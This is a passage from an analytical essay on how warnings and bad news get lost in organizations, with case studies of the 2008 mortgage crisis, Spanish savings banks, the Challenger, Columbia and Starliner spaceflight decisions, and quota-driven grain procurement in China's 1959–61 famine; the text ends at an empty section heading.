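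The managers typically borrowed about 80 percent of a house's price throughout the period, much like the other groups, and they did not favour states where lenders can't pursue a borrower's other property. This is evidence against the idea that they knew about the bubble and counted on their lenders to bear the loss. Nor do they seem to have bought houses simply to enjoy them while the bonuses lasted. If they had, they should have spent less relative to their income, but the average price they paid rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income. In 2007 and 2008 they sold many of the houses they had bought in the boom, apparently often because they had lost their jobs, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

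Cheng and colleagues caution that the managers were not subprime borrowers (people with poor credit records), so their home purchases reveal little about what they thought of subprime loans. The managers may also have protected themselves in ways that public records do not show, such as by betting against homebuilders' shares, though such bets were costly and only loosely tied to the value of a particular house.

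The test also does not show whether the managers' jobs encouraged their optimism. Cheng and colleagues say that false beliefs and bad incentives can reinforce each other. Lenders who are paid per loan have little reason to check borrowers, and even less if they think house prices never fall.

It is also possible that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the crash. A preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), included real estate lawyers, who bought less aggressively and did significantly better than the mortgage managers. This would suggest that people who knew the market but did not trade in it could see the danger. The published article does not use the lawyers, so the result deserves little weight.

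### Lies about individual loans

Many people in the industry knew that the loans were not as described, whatever the managers thought of house prices. One study in Griffin's review found that 48.8 percent of the loans in mortgage securities without an agency guarantee had at least one of an inflated house valuation, an undisclosed second loan on the house, or a false statement that the owner would live there. About 10 percent had an undisclosed second loan and about 7 percent a false statement about occupancy, so most of the total comes from inflated valuations. The total leaves out exaggerated incomes, which were also common.

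The valuations are the least certain part of the total, because the study judged them against a computer model's estimate of each house's value. But 45 percent of valuations in another study exactly matched the sale price, and inflated valuations were especially common where they would bring a loan under a round-number limit, such as 80 percent of the house's value. Some economists have argued that appraisers merely made random errors, which would not explain either pattern. Appraisers also got less repeat business if they valued a house below the agreed price.

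Hidden second loans are better evidence of lying. In about two thirds of cases, the same lender had made both loans, so it must have known about the one it did not report. The investment banks also knew about problems, because they paid outside firms to check samples of loans. They put many of the loans that failed into the securities anyway. They apparently used the results to bargain for a lower price from the lender, but did not pass them on to investors.

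Banks have paid at least $137 billion in public settlements over these practices. A bank may settle just to end an expensive case, but at least 11 banks also agreed to detailed statements of what they had done. These statements matter because Griffin is not neutral. He owns a consulting firm that has worked for the US Department of Justice on such cases, and another of his firms is a party to lawsuits against banks.

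The rating agencies had their own reasons to be lenient. Moody's and S&P used very different models for CDOs, but agreed on a AAA rating 93 percent of the time. An agency whose model gave a lower grade than its competitor's often raised its grade to match. Without these adjustments, the typical AAA rating would have been BBB, several grades lower.

The agencies also assumed that the securities inside a CDO would fail almost independently. Suppose a CDO contains ten securities, each with a 20 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that at least five fail is about 3 percent. If all ten depend on the same national house prices and fail together, that chance is 20 percent.

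Incentives influenced the rating agencies' assumptions about correlation. A Moody's analyst warned that higher correlations would make AAA ratings harder to achieve, and S&P held back a stricter model because using it might lose the agency business. Both agencies may still have failed to foresee a national crash, since American house prices had not previously fallen everywhere at once.

Griffin also sorted California's zip codes by the share of their loans between 2003 and 2006 that came from lenders with the worst records of misreporting. House prices fell by an average of 44.6 percent between 2007 and 2010 where these lenders made more than 15 percent of the loans, and by 5.4 percent where they made less than 3 percent.

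Griffin notes that this is only a correlation. Dishonest lenders may have pushed prices up by lending to people who could not repay, or they may have gone where prices were already rising. He cites evidence for the first explanation, including a study that controlled for earlier price growth and found the same pattern. Even so, the effect of fraud is hard to separate from that of reckless but honest lending, since the same lenders often did both.

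### Dishonest about loans, optimistic about prices

The two sets of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a lender lends $200,000 on a house worth $200,000 and gets an appraiser to value the house at $230,000. The loan appears to be only 87 percent of the house's value. If prices rise 10 percent and the borrower runs out of money, he can sell the house for $220,000 and repay the loan. If prices fall 20 percent, the house is worth $160,000 and somebody loses $40,000. A lender who expects prices to rise can therefore lie about the house's value and still believe the investors will get their money back.

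The lies may even have added to the optimism. If bad loans pushed up house prices, they also made defaults rarer for a while, because borrowers in trouble could sell at a profit. A manager who looked at the record of recent loans would have found it reassuring.

Griffin doubts that banks could see so many bad loans and still have confidence in housing. He argues that the house-purchase test left out the senior people who knew how widespread the fraud was, which is a reasonable objection. He also argues that the managers it covered may have planned to sell before the peak or thought their own area was safe. These explanations fit the data less well, since the managers did not sell in time and bought most eagerly in Southern California, where prices had risen most.

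He also points out that dishonest lenders kept lending in desert areas with plenty of building land, where nobody could reasonably expect a housing boom. This is good evidence that those lenders did not care what happened to the loans. But unlike the managers who bought second homes, they did not need a view of future prices, because they sold the loans on.

The banks' losses also suggest that they knew the loans were bad but misjudged the consequences. Several large banks bet against the lower tranches of subprime securities while keeping AAA tranches. According to Griffin, they planned to collect on the bets when borrowers defaulted and then sell the AAA tranches. But those tranches lost value faster than the banks expected, and the banks could not sell them in time. Griffin's tentative explanation is that bankers thought poorly of subprime loans but believed their firms were properly hedged.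 He finds no consensus among researchers on whether the top bankers saw the crisis coming.

Pay and promotion did not discourage the lying. Employees who had signed the documents for fraudulent securities kept their jobs and were promoted about as often as colleagues elsewhere in the same banks. Griffin thinks this is probably because they had done what their superiors wanted.

### What executives lost and what they had already taken out

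Bank chief executives did not buy and sell mortgage securities themselves, but most owned many shares in their banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that the executives did not sell these shares ahead of the crisis, and found no evidence that they hedged them. On average, each executive lost $30 million. Banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to shareholders' interests did no better in the crisis, and some evidence suggests they did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that the executives had taken risks they believed were good for shareholders.

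This is good evidence that most chief executives did not expect a collapse, but weaker evidence that their incentives were harmless. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, and creditors and taxpayers bear any further losses, so an executive who serves the shareholders may still take more risk than is good for everyone else. Shares in one's own company are also a less reliable guide to beliefs than a house, because people may keep the shares out of loyalty.

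Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) objected in *The Wages of Failure* that the losses were incomplete evidence, and added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers had received since 2000. Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency in March 2008, and Lehman went bankrupt that September.

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
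| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |
| Cash bonuses | over $300 million | over $150 million |
| Cash from selling shares and options | about $1.1 billion | about $850 million |
| Total cash taken out | about $1.4 billion | about $1 billion |

James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, held shares worth $963 million at their peak and sold them for $61 million. Richard Fuld of Lehman lost $931 million on his shares. But the executive teams at both firms had taken out far more cash than their holdings had been worth in 2000, and nobody made them return their bonuses. Shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money.

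Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since otherwise they would have sold all their shares. But they argue that an executive can be right to think a collapse unlikely and still have an incentive to risk it. Suppose a safe strategy would pay him 60 a year in cash, while a risky one would pay 100 but carry a 5 percent chance each year of a collapse that would cost him 500 in shares and future pay. The risk earns him an extra 40 a year and costs him 25 on average, so he takes it. He does not expect a collapse in any one year, but the chance of one over ten years is about 40 percent.

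It is uncertain whether real executives reasoned like this, and Bebchuk and colleagues say only that the possibility should be taken seriously. Later research gives the idea some support. A 2018 study by Kolasinski and Yang, which Griffin cites, found that firms whose chief executives could cash out their pay sooner had invested more in subprime loans, lost more in the crisis and paid larger fines for fraud. Fahlenbrach and Stulz had found no such harm from cash bonuses or stock options, perhaps because they did not measure how soon executives could cash out.

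### Spain's savings banks

Spain also had a housing bubble, and its savings banks, the *cajas*, lent heavily to property developers. By the time of the crisis, the *cajas* made up half of the Spanish financial system, according to Santos (2014). They had no shareholders. Local and regional governments, depositors, employees and founders appointed their boards, and the profits went to reserves and charitable work.

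*Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?* (Cuñat and Garicano, 2010) uses career data on the people who had chaired these Spanish savings banks since 2001. Only a third of the most recent chairmen had any postgraduate education, and about half had previously worked in banking. Banks whose chairmen had neither qualification had around 40 percent more bad loans than banks whose chairmen had both. In July 2009 the difference was about 2 percentage points, and between 4 and 5 percent of the average bank's loans were bad.

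If the unskilled chairmen had simply taken a gamble that happened to fail, their banks should have earned more than the others during the boom, but in 2006 they earned less. But the evidence covers fewer than 40 banks, and something else may have caused both the weak appointments and the bad loans. Cuñat and Garicano also left out one failed bank, where 17.3 percent of loans were bad, because they thought its figures were not comparable. Including it makes the result for postgraduate education statistically insignificant.

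Many chairmen were political appointees, and Cuñat and Garicano concluded that using the savings banks as comfortable posts for politicians had been extremely costly. The share of bad loans was about 0.8 percentage points higher at banks chaired by former elected officials. But in this sample, chairmen with a political past were no more likely than others to lack education or banking experience. The three Basque savings banks were among Spain's most cautious lenders despite having some of its most political boards.

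Two banks in Andalusia show how varied the appointments were. Unicaja's chairman had a doctorate in economics and had been a deputy minister in the regional government, and 2.9 percent of the bank's loans were bad. CajaSur had links to the Catholic Church through its founders. Its last three chairmen had all been priests, and 7.8 percent of its loans were bad.

The shortage of skill therefore had a broadly political cause. The group that controlled a bank could give the top job to one of its own, and no shareholder or hostile bidder could remove an incompetent chairman.

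The boom also made bad chairmen hard to spot. Very few Spanish borrowers defaulted between 1998 and 2007, when the banks were making their worst loans. LSE's *Addressing significant hidden factor behind Spain's failed banks* describes later work by Garicano and two economists at American universities, who argued that long periods of good times make it hard to tell skill from luck.

Cuñat and Garicano recommended splitting the chairman's job by law. Someone with advanced knowledge of finance would run the bank, and a representative of society would run the foundation that spent the bank's profits on charity. Politicians could then still compete for control of the charitable money without deciding who got loans.

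## Why NASA flew Challenger and Columbia despite known faults

NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard. Both times, the fault behind the loss had appeared on earlier flights that landed safely, and people at NASA knew about it. A run of safe flights can mislead engineers. Researchers still disagree about whether the managers knowingly took a risk or had sincerely stopped seeing it as one.

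### The seals

Each shuttle took off with two solid rocket boosters. Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments. When a booster ignited, the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the first ring had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. If it was late, hot gas blew past it, and by then the second ring might have lost contact with the metal.

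The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, reported in June 1986 that one of these joints had failed on the right-hand booster. The Rogers Commission said that NASA and Thiokol at first overlooked the faulty design, then did not fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

In December 1982, NASA began listing the booster O-rings as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The rings came back from several flights eroded or with soot between them. In July 1985, after gas had eroded a secondary O-ring, NASA placed a constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, waived it for six consecutive flights before Challenger's last.

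Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the rings. But the Rogers Commission found no mention of them in the papers that certified Challenger for flight. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Marshall did not count erosion as an anomaly, so erosion never entered the system for reporting anomalies to Aldrich.

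### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. The rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, and that flight had left the most soot. Thiokol's engineers in Utah prepared charts in a few hours, some by hand, and presented them to NASA by telephone that evening.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, argued that cold rubber would be harder and would seal more slowly, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. Tests suggested that the second ring was a reliable backup only for about the first 0.17 seconds. If the first ring took longer than that to seal, there might be no seal at all. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

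Someone on the line pointed out that a flight launched at 75°F had also come back with soot. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the colder flight was blacker and there was much more of it, but he could not quantify the danger. He had been trying since October to get better data on how the rubber behaved. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

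Thiokol asked for five minutes and muted the line for about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing, using a sketch and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Mason and Lund, made the decision. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much material as it had in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

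Lund later explained that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that a booster was ready, but that night his team found itself trying to prove that the booster would fail, and couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that this was impossible to prove, since five of the joints held even on the day of the accident.

Because of the muted line, NASA's managers learned that Thiokol had changed its recommendation but not that its engineers still objected. When Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. William Lucas, Marshall's director, told the Commission he would have objected to the launch if he had known that almost all the engineers opposed it, though any manager had reason to say so after the accident. Later that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the weather facing the booster recovery ships but did not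 mention the rings. Mulloy testified that the rings were a matter for his level and that he regarded the question as resolved.

### The flights missing from the discussion

The argument about temperature rested on two flights with soot, one cold and one warm, which together seemed to show no clear link between temperature and damage. Nobody compared them with the undamaged flights until after the accident, when the Commission did so for all 24 earlier launches.

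| Temperature of the rings at launch | Flights | Flights with damage in these joints |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest flights would be about 0.3 percent. In 1989 three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, used data from before the accident to estimate that the risk of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13 percent.

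The comparison takes a few minutes and no knowledge of rockets, so the failure to make it looks like a cognitive limit. The design scholar Edward Tufte blamed the engineers for poor charts. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers did not have all the temperatures they would have needed. Either way, better charts would have strengthened a recommendation that the engineers had already made to their managers.

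### Pressure to launch

The most familiar explanation for the managers' decision is pressure to launch. NASA had promised that the shuttle would be cheap and routine, which required frequent flights. It flew nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. Challenger's launch had already slipped several times, most recently on the day of the decision because of high winds. Thiokol was also negotiating its next booster contract. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. This resembles the multitasking problem, because launches are much easier to measure than the loss of a safety margin.

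However, everyone involved stood to lose far more from an explosion than from a short delay, and Thiokol's first suggestion that afternoon was only to wait until midday or later. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an accident is 1,000 times as bad as a day's delay. Launching then makes sense only if the risk of an accident is below 0.1 percent. Mulloy, though, was worried about a rule that might ground the shuttle for two months. If that is 60 times as bad as a day's delay, launching makes sense at any risk below 6 percent. In either case, a manager who believed the risk was 13 percent would have waited. Pressure can therefore explain the launch only if the managers also underestimated the danger. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

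### How damage became acceptable

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that many apparent safety violations were allowed under NASA's rules. The rules permitted waivers, for example, and managers had filed them openly. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves recommended earlier launches despite known O-ring damage. Vaughan had started with the theory that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, but she abandoned it after testing it against NASA's internal documents and interviews.

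Vaughan described a cycle she called the normalization of deviance. An O-ring comes back damaged, although the design allowed for no damage. Engineers investigate, work out how much damage the ring could survive, and declare the risk acceptable. The next flight lands safely. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with the damage they accepted last time instead of with the original design.

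Boisjoly's testimony supports her. His main chart that night came unchanged from an earlier presentation in Washington, and he said it set out the reasons for continuing to fly. Even Boisjoly, the launch's most determined opponent, had accepted the damage within the range of temperatures he knew. Feynman thought the reasoning about margins was wrong from the start. He argued that a ring burning a third of the way through, when it should not burn at all, is a sign of bad design, not a safety factor of three.

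Safe flights also seemed to confirm that the risk was small, though they were weak evidence. If a fault destroys a shuttle on one flight in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99²⁴, or 79 percent. If the fault is harmless, the chance is 100 percent. The 24 safe flights therefore barely helped distinguish a harmless fault from one that would probably destroy a shuttle within a few years.

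Vaughan also argued that the division of labour hid the pattern without anyone having to conceal it. Each review summarized the one below it. By 1985, Aldrich testified, the reviews included only a note that erosion had happened again and was of no concern. This is close to what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption. Marshall even ordered new casings to test a better joint, but the money came directly from headquarters and did not go through Aldrich. On the morning of the launch, a crew checking for ice measured about 8°F on the lower part of the right-hand booster but did not report it, because no launch rule covered the temperature of that surface.

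### Perrow's reply

Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for arguing that accidents are inevitable in some complex technologies, disagreed with Vaughan in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. He thought her explanation substituted culture for power. In his view, engineers warned of a danger and managers with a schedule to keep overruled them.

Vaughan's account is strongest for the years up to 1985, when engineers and managers mostly agreed that the damage was tolerable, while Perrow's is stronger for the night of 27 January. The engineers had not come to accept a launch at 26°F, and Lund changed his recommendation after his superior told him to think like a manager. The managers had some technical grounds, because the caucus discussed tests in which rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed. But those tests had little bearing on Boisjoly's main worry that a cold ring would move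 too slowly.

Some of the evidence fits both accounts. Boisjoly testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. Vaughan could attribute this deference to culture, and Perrow could say that it is how power normally works. Vaughan also accepts that there was pressure, but she thinks it had shaped what people at NASA regarded as normal, so nobody had to consciously weigh safety against the schedule. Her account implies that reform should mainly have given NASA ways to notice slow changes in what it accepted, while Perrow's implies that it should have given engineers the power to stop a launch.

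### Columbia

After 1986 NASA redesigned the joint and created a new safety office at headquarters. The joints did not destroy another shuttle. But on 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's case study of the accident (2013) puts the piece at 21 to 27 inches long and its speed relative to the shuttle at more than 400 miles per hour. On 1 February, as Columbia returned through the atmosphere, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up.

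The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Findings* (2003) state that foam had come off large areas of the tank on almost all flights, for reasons NASA did not fully understand. The design did not allow for foam strikes on the shuttle, but repairing the damage had become routine maintenance. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster, and for the first time managers did not classify a loss of foam from there as an in-flight anomaly. Marshall had treated O-ring erosion the same way.

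While Columbia was in orbit, NASA staff made three requests for images of the wing, which the military could have taken. Spaceflight Now reports from the Board's text that NASA also missed at least eight opportunities to discover the damage. The head of the team managing the mission asked who needed the images, found no official requirement for them, and did not pursue them. The engineers would have had to show that the wing was damaged to get the photographs that could show it, which put them in much the same position as Lund's team in 1986. Their computer analysis was little help because its developers had tested it only on debris hundreds of times smaller than the piece that hit the wing.

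NASA was under pressure again, this time to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and treating the foam as a danger would have delayed later flights. The Board concluded that NASA's management practices had caused the accident as much as the foam had.

Few of the people who launched Challenger were still in charge in 2003, so the second accident is good evidence against blaming a few bad managers. It also shows that NASA had learned to distrust O-ring damage but not other kinds of damage it had come to accept. But it does not settle the dispute between Vaughan and Perrow, because both the habit of accepting damage and the pressure to fly had persisted. The Board's report drew heavily on Vaughan's ideas, but it is not independent support for them because she worked on the Board's staff.

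The failure of the safety reforms fits Perrow's view somewhat better. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the 1986 teleconference. In 2003 NASA did have safety staff assigned to the mission, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they had not spoken up. Their funding came from the programme they were supposed to check. However, Columbia's managers seem to have sincerely believed that foam could not do serious harm. A more powerful safety office would have helped only if its staff had doubted this.

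Both faults look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted more than 3,000 waivers in force for critical shuttle parts, so managers could not have grounded the fleet over every known fault and still flown it. Between the two accidents, 87 missions landed safely.

### Whether the bosses preferred not to know

A warning might also stop below the top because the boss takes care not to know, as in a model by Garicano and Rayo. They introduce it as a case in which a subordinate hides compromising information to protect his boss, though in the formal version he doesn't collect the information or write it down because she doesn't ask for it. Their example is a White House lawyer who told President George W. Bush in 2002 that, for his own protection, he did not need to know the details of how the United States was interrogating prisoners.

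In this model, information that people can prove stays hidden because a boss who never asked for it can plead ignorance. Such information normally comes out, because people with good news show it and everyone then assumes that those who stay silent have bad news. With the odds used earlier, the boss prefers not to know whenever success is worth more than about 5.6 times as much to her as stopping. Large rewards for success therefore discourage questions, but if hopeless projects are common enough, she will ask however large the rewards are.

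The Challenger record fits the model's assumption that managers are blamed less for problems they did not know about. The Commission blamed the managers at Marshall and Thiokol, who had known about the objections, far more than Aldrich and Moore, who had not. The rest of the record fits the model poorly. Twice on 27 January, NASA's top managers told everyone on the mission's management team to report any problems, and the programme's rules required critical problems to be reported to Aldrich. Nothing in the testimony suggests that he wanted not to know. Mulloy and Reinartz may have believed the matter was closed. If they withheld the objections on purpose, they more likely did so to protect the launch than to protect Aldrich, which would make it strategic communication.

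Columbia fits the model a little better, because managers could have had pictures of the wing and chose not to. The head of the management team also doubted that anyone could do much about a damaged wing in orbit, and in the model people ask less when stopping is worth little. But someone who believes nothing can be done has no reason to ask, even if nobody would punish her. The Board later judged that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew, so the pictures could have been very valuable.

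### Starliner

In June 2024 NASA sent astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward to dock. The crew and controllers got four of the thrusters working again. After months of argument, NASA brought the capsule back empty in September. The astronauts came home in March 2025 on a capsule built by Boeing's competitor SpaceX.

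In February 2026, NASA published a report by an independent team that had interviewed 66 people. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that thrusters had also failed on both earlier, uncrewed test flights. Investigators had often stopped before finding the root cause and settled for a fix or an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then accepted the risk for the crewed flight without determining whether the thrusters would overheat. Vaughan's account of Challenger describes much the same process.

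Some people interviewed for the report thought that managers at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme were lobbying for Starliner when they presented data. One said that taking the opposite position felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some also felt they had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) adds that staff saw leaders as dismissive of dissenting views and complained of selective data sharing. These are recollections of a bitter dispute, and the people who lost the argument may have been the most likely to complain.

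The evidence of pressure is easier to check. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date. The mission took more than 30 launch attempts. According to Michigan Public (2026), NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, blamed these attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". NASA also wanted two companies that could carry its astronauts, and now concedes that this aim influenced engineering decisions.

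But NASA also didn't know things it could have known. Its contract let Boeing work largely unsupervised. *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 report by the agency's inspector general, found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience. NASA did not use its limited right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator, so it never fully analyzed the failures there. Since early in its development, Starliner had also lacked a required level of backup for the engine burn that brings it home, and nobody noticed until shortly before the crewed flight.

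Protective silence may help explain what happened afterwards. NASA took 21 months to classify the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which requires an independent investigation. At first the commercial crew programme investigated itself. Isaacman (2026), in *Message from Jared Isaacman*, told staff that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the decision not to declare a mishap. The inspector general blamed ambiguous rules on reporting mishaps. Both explanations may be right, since people who would rather not apply a rule can ignore it more easily if it is ambiguous. The thruster failures were public knowledge, though, so the delay did more to protect the programme from an independent investigation than to hide the failures.

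Isaacman is not a neutral witness, because he took over after the flight and can blame his predecessors, and because he had twice flown to orbit as a private SpaceX customer. But the investigators finished their report before he took office.

Unlike the engineers in 1986 and 2003, those who doubted Starliner got the outcome they wanted. Another thruster failed during the empty capsule's descent, and if the one remaining backup had failed too, a crew on board would have died. The SpaceX capsule made it much easier to be cautious than it had been with Columbia, whose crew had no other spacecraft ready to bring them home. The investigators thought NASA's wish for a second supplier had led it to take too much risk with Starliner, but having two suppliers also gave the astronauts a safer way back. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports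 that Starliner will not carry astronauts again until 2028, because it needs more safety redesigns.

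## What planners did not know and officials did not say in China's famine of 1959 to 1961

Between 1959 and 1961, a famine in China killed at least 16.5 million people and perhaps as many as 45 million, mostly in the countryside. In the late 1950s, news of a harvest had to pass from the collective farm through the county, the prefecture and the province to reach Beijing. Some economists argue that the state could not adjust its demands for grain when harvests fell, while others argue that officials hid the poor harvests. Their dispute overlaps with an older one about whether a central planner can know enough to run an economy, a question that AI has reopened.

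### How the state took grain and learned about harvests

By 1958 the Chinese state controlled almost all of the country's food. It had merged private farms into collectives, banned private storage and trade of grain, and stopped peasants from moving away. Around November each year, it took part of the harvest to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. Peasants ate the rest in communal kitchens. When a kitchen ran out, the peasants who ate there had no other legal source of food.

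The central government set a grain quota for each province, the provinces divided theirs among prefectures, and so on down to the collectives. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how slowly this system responded to new information. Quotas depended on past harvests and on an estimate of what peasants needed for food and seed. Officials often took more than a year to establish the size of a harvest, so in practice the quotas were based on figures from two or more years earlier. A committee of about seven people made virtually all the decisions.

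In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize rapidly. About 41 million people left farming within a year, many of them to make iron and steel. The state also began to base quotas on forecasts of the coming harvest, according to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a preliminary draft by Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016).

In 1958, local officials competed to announce miraculous harvests, known as "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. In June, a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat harvest equal to about 15 tonnes a hectare. By September, the highest claim for rice, from Guangdong, was about 450 tonnes a hectare. The actual average for grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes. All 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues list exaggerated their output, from Jilin, which added 13 percent, to Shandong, which reported about four times what it had grown.

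The leaders in Beijing did not believe all of this. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that the harvest was 425 million tonnes after allowing for exaggeration, and at least 375 million. The actual harvest was about 200 million. Mao worried about having too much grain and proposed planting less, and the area sown with grain shrank by about a tenth in 1959.

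The harvest fell by 15 percent in 1959 and by about as much again in 1960. Yet in 1959 the state took more grain than the year before and exported 4.2 million tonnes, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. Bernstein (1984), in *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants*, quotes two Chinese economists who put the state's share of the 1959 harvest at over 28 percent, after subtracting the grain it sold back to villages. The usual share was 15 to 20 percent, and the economists blamed false reports for the increase.

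### Why the most productive regions starved

China grew enough food in 1959 to keep everyone alive. Meng and colleagues estimate that after the state had taken its share, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person a day. They estimate that people of all ages needed an average of 804 calories to survive, and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy growth in children. The survival figure seems very low for farm workers, but the rural average also exceeded the higher figure. An older estimate by other researchers, 1,820 calories for the whole country, would mean hunger but hardly mass starvation.

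The average hid large differences between places. In most years, a province's grain output per head was not clearly related to its death rate, but in the first two years of the famine, provinces that grew more grain per head had higher death rates.

False harvest figures could have created this pattern if officials exaggerated most where people were dying. To check, Meng and colleagues estimated each province's harvest from its weather, soil, land area and population, based on how these had related to harvests before and after the Great Leap. They found the same pattern. They also found in the 1990 census that the generation born around the famine was especially small in counties well suited to growing grain.

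Their explanation is that the state fixed quotas in advance and took a larger share from better land. They illustrate it with an imaginary country where a city and two farming regions, A and B, each need 100 tonnes of food. Normally A grows 250 tonnes and B grows 170, but one year in five both harvests are 20 percent lower. A planner who wants to treat all three places equally adds the average harvests, 240 and 163 tonnes, and divides the total by three, which gives each place about 134 tonnes. He therefore takes 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B every year, whatever they harvest.

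| Tonnes | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Food after the quota | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food after the quota | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year, A's harvest falls by 50 tonnes and B's by 34, but the quotas stay the same. A, the better farming region, starves even though the country has 336 tonnes and needs only 300.

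To estimate how many deaths this caused, Meng and colleagues used figures at least two years old to calculate the harvest a planner would have expected in each province, then compared it with the actual harvest. Death rates were higher when the shortfall was larger. Their model implies that 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths would not have happened if quotas had matched actual harvests everywhere.

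They call this a crude calculation. A province with a large shortfall had also lost much of its harvest, and whatever ruined the harvest, such as sending farmers to make steel, may also have killed people in other ways. The lower figure of 32 percent comes from a version that tries to account for how zealously each province pursued the Great Leap.

### Officials with something to gain

Some provinces gave up much more of their grain than others, perhaps because of their leaders' ambitions. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provincial leaders who were alternate members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with those who were full members. Alternate members ranked lower and could hope to become full members, which brought far more power and privilege. Full members had less to hope for, because the only step left was the Politburo, which had about 20 members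 and was very hard to enter without a revolutionary past. Most of its members had founded the party, gone through the Long March of the 1930s or fought as guerrillas before 1949, according to a summary quoted in *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011).

Officials of both ranks worked under the same quota system, so a difference in outcomes between them would suggest that what they stood to gain influenced their actions. Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternate members had about 3 percent higher excess procurement and about 1.1 more deaths per 1,000 people. They attributed almost 17 percent of the excess death rate to rank alone.

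These numbers are not safe to use. The *American Political Science Review*, which published the article, warned in a 2023 *Expression of Concern* that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. Kung and Chen say the original data are no longer available.

Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared only the leaders just above and just below the line between the two ranks. This is a better test because leaders close to the line should be alike in most other respects. He found a difference in procurement three times as large as the average difference. But Kung also co-wrote the first article, so this is not independent confirmation.

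Other evidence that zeal helped officials' careers does not depend on these statistics. Fan and colleagues describe how Mao promoted Ke Qingshi, a loyal supporter, to the Politburo in 1958, while Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan, lost his post. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap and the false harvest reports in a letter to Mao, who had him purged. Officials could see from these cases what might happen to them if they reported a bad harvest.

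### Whether Beijing knew

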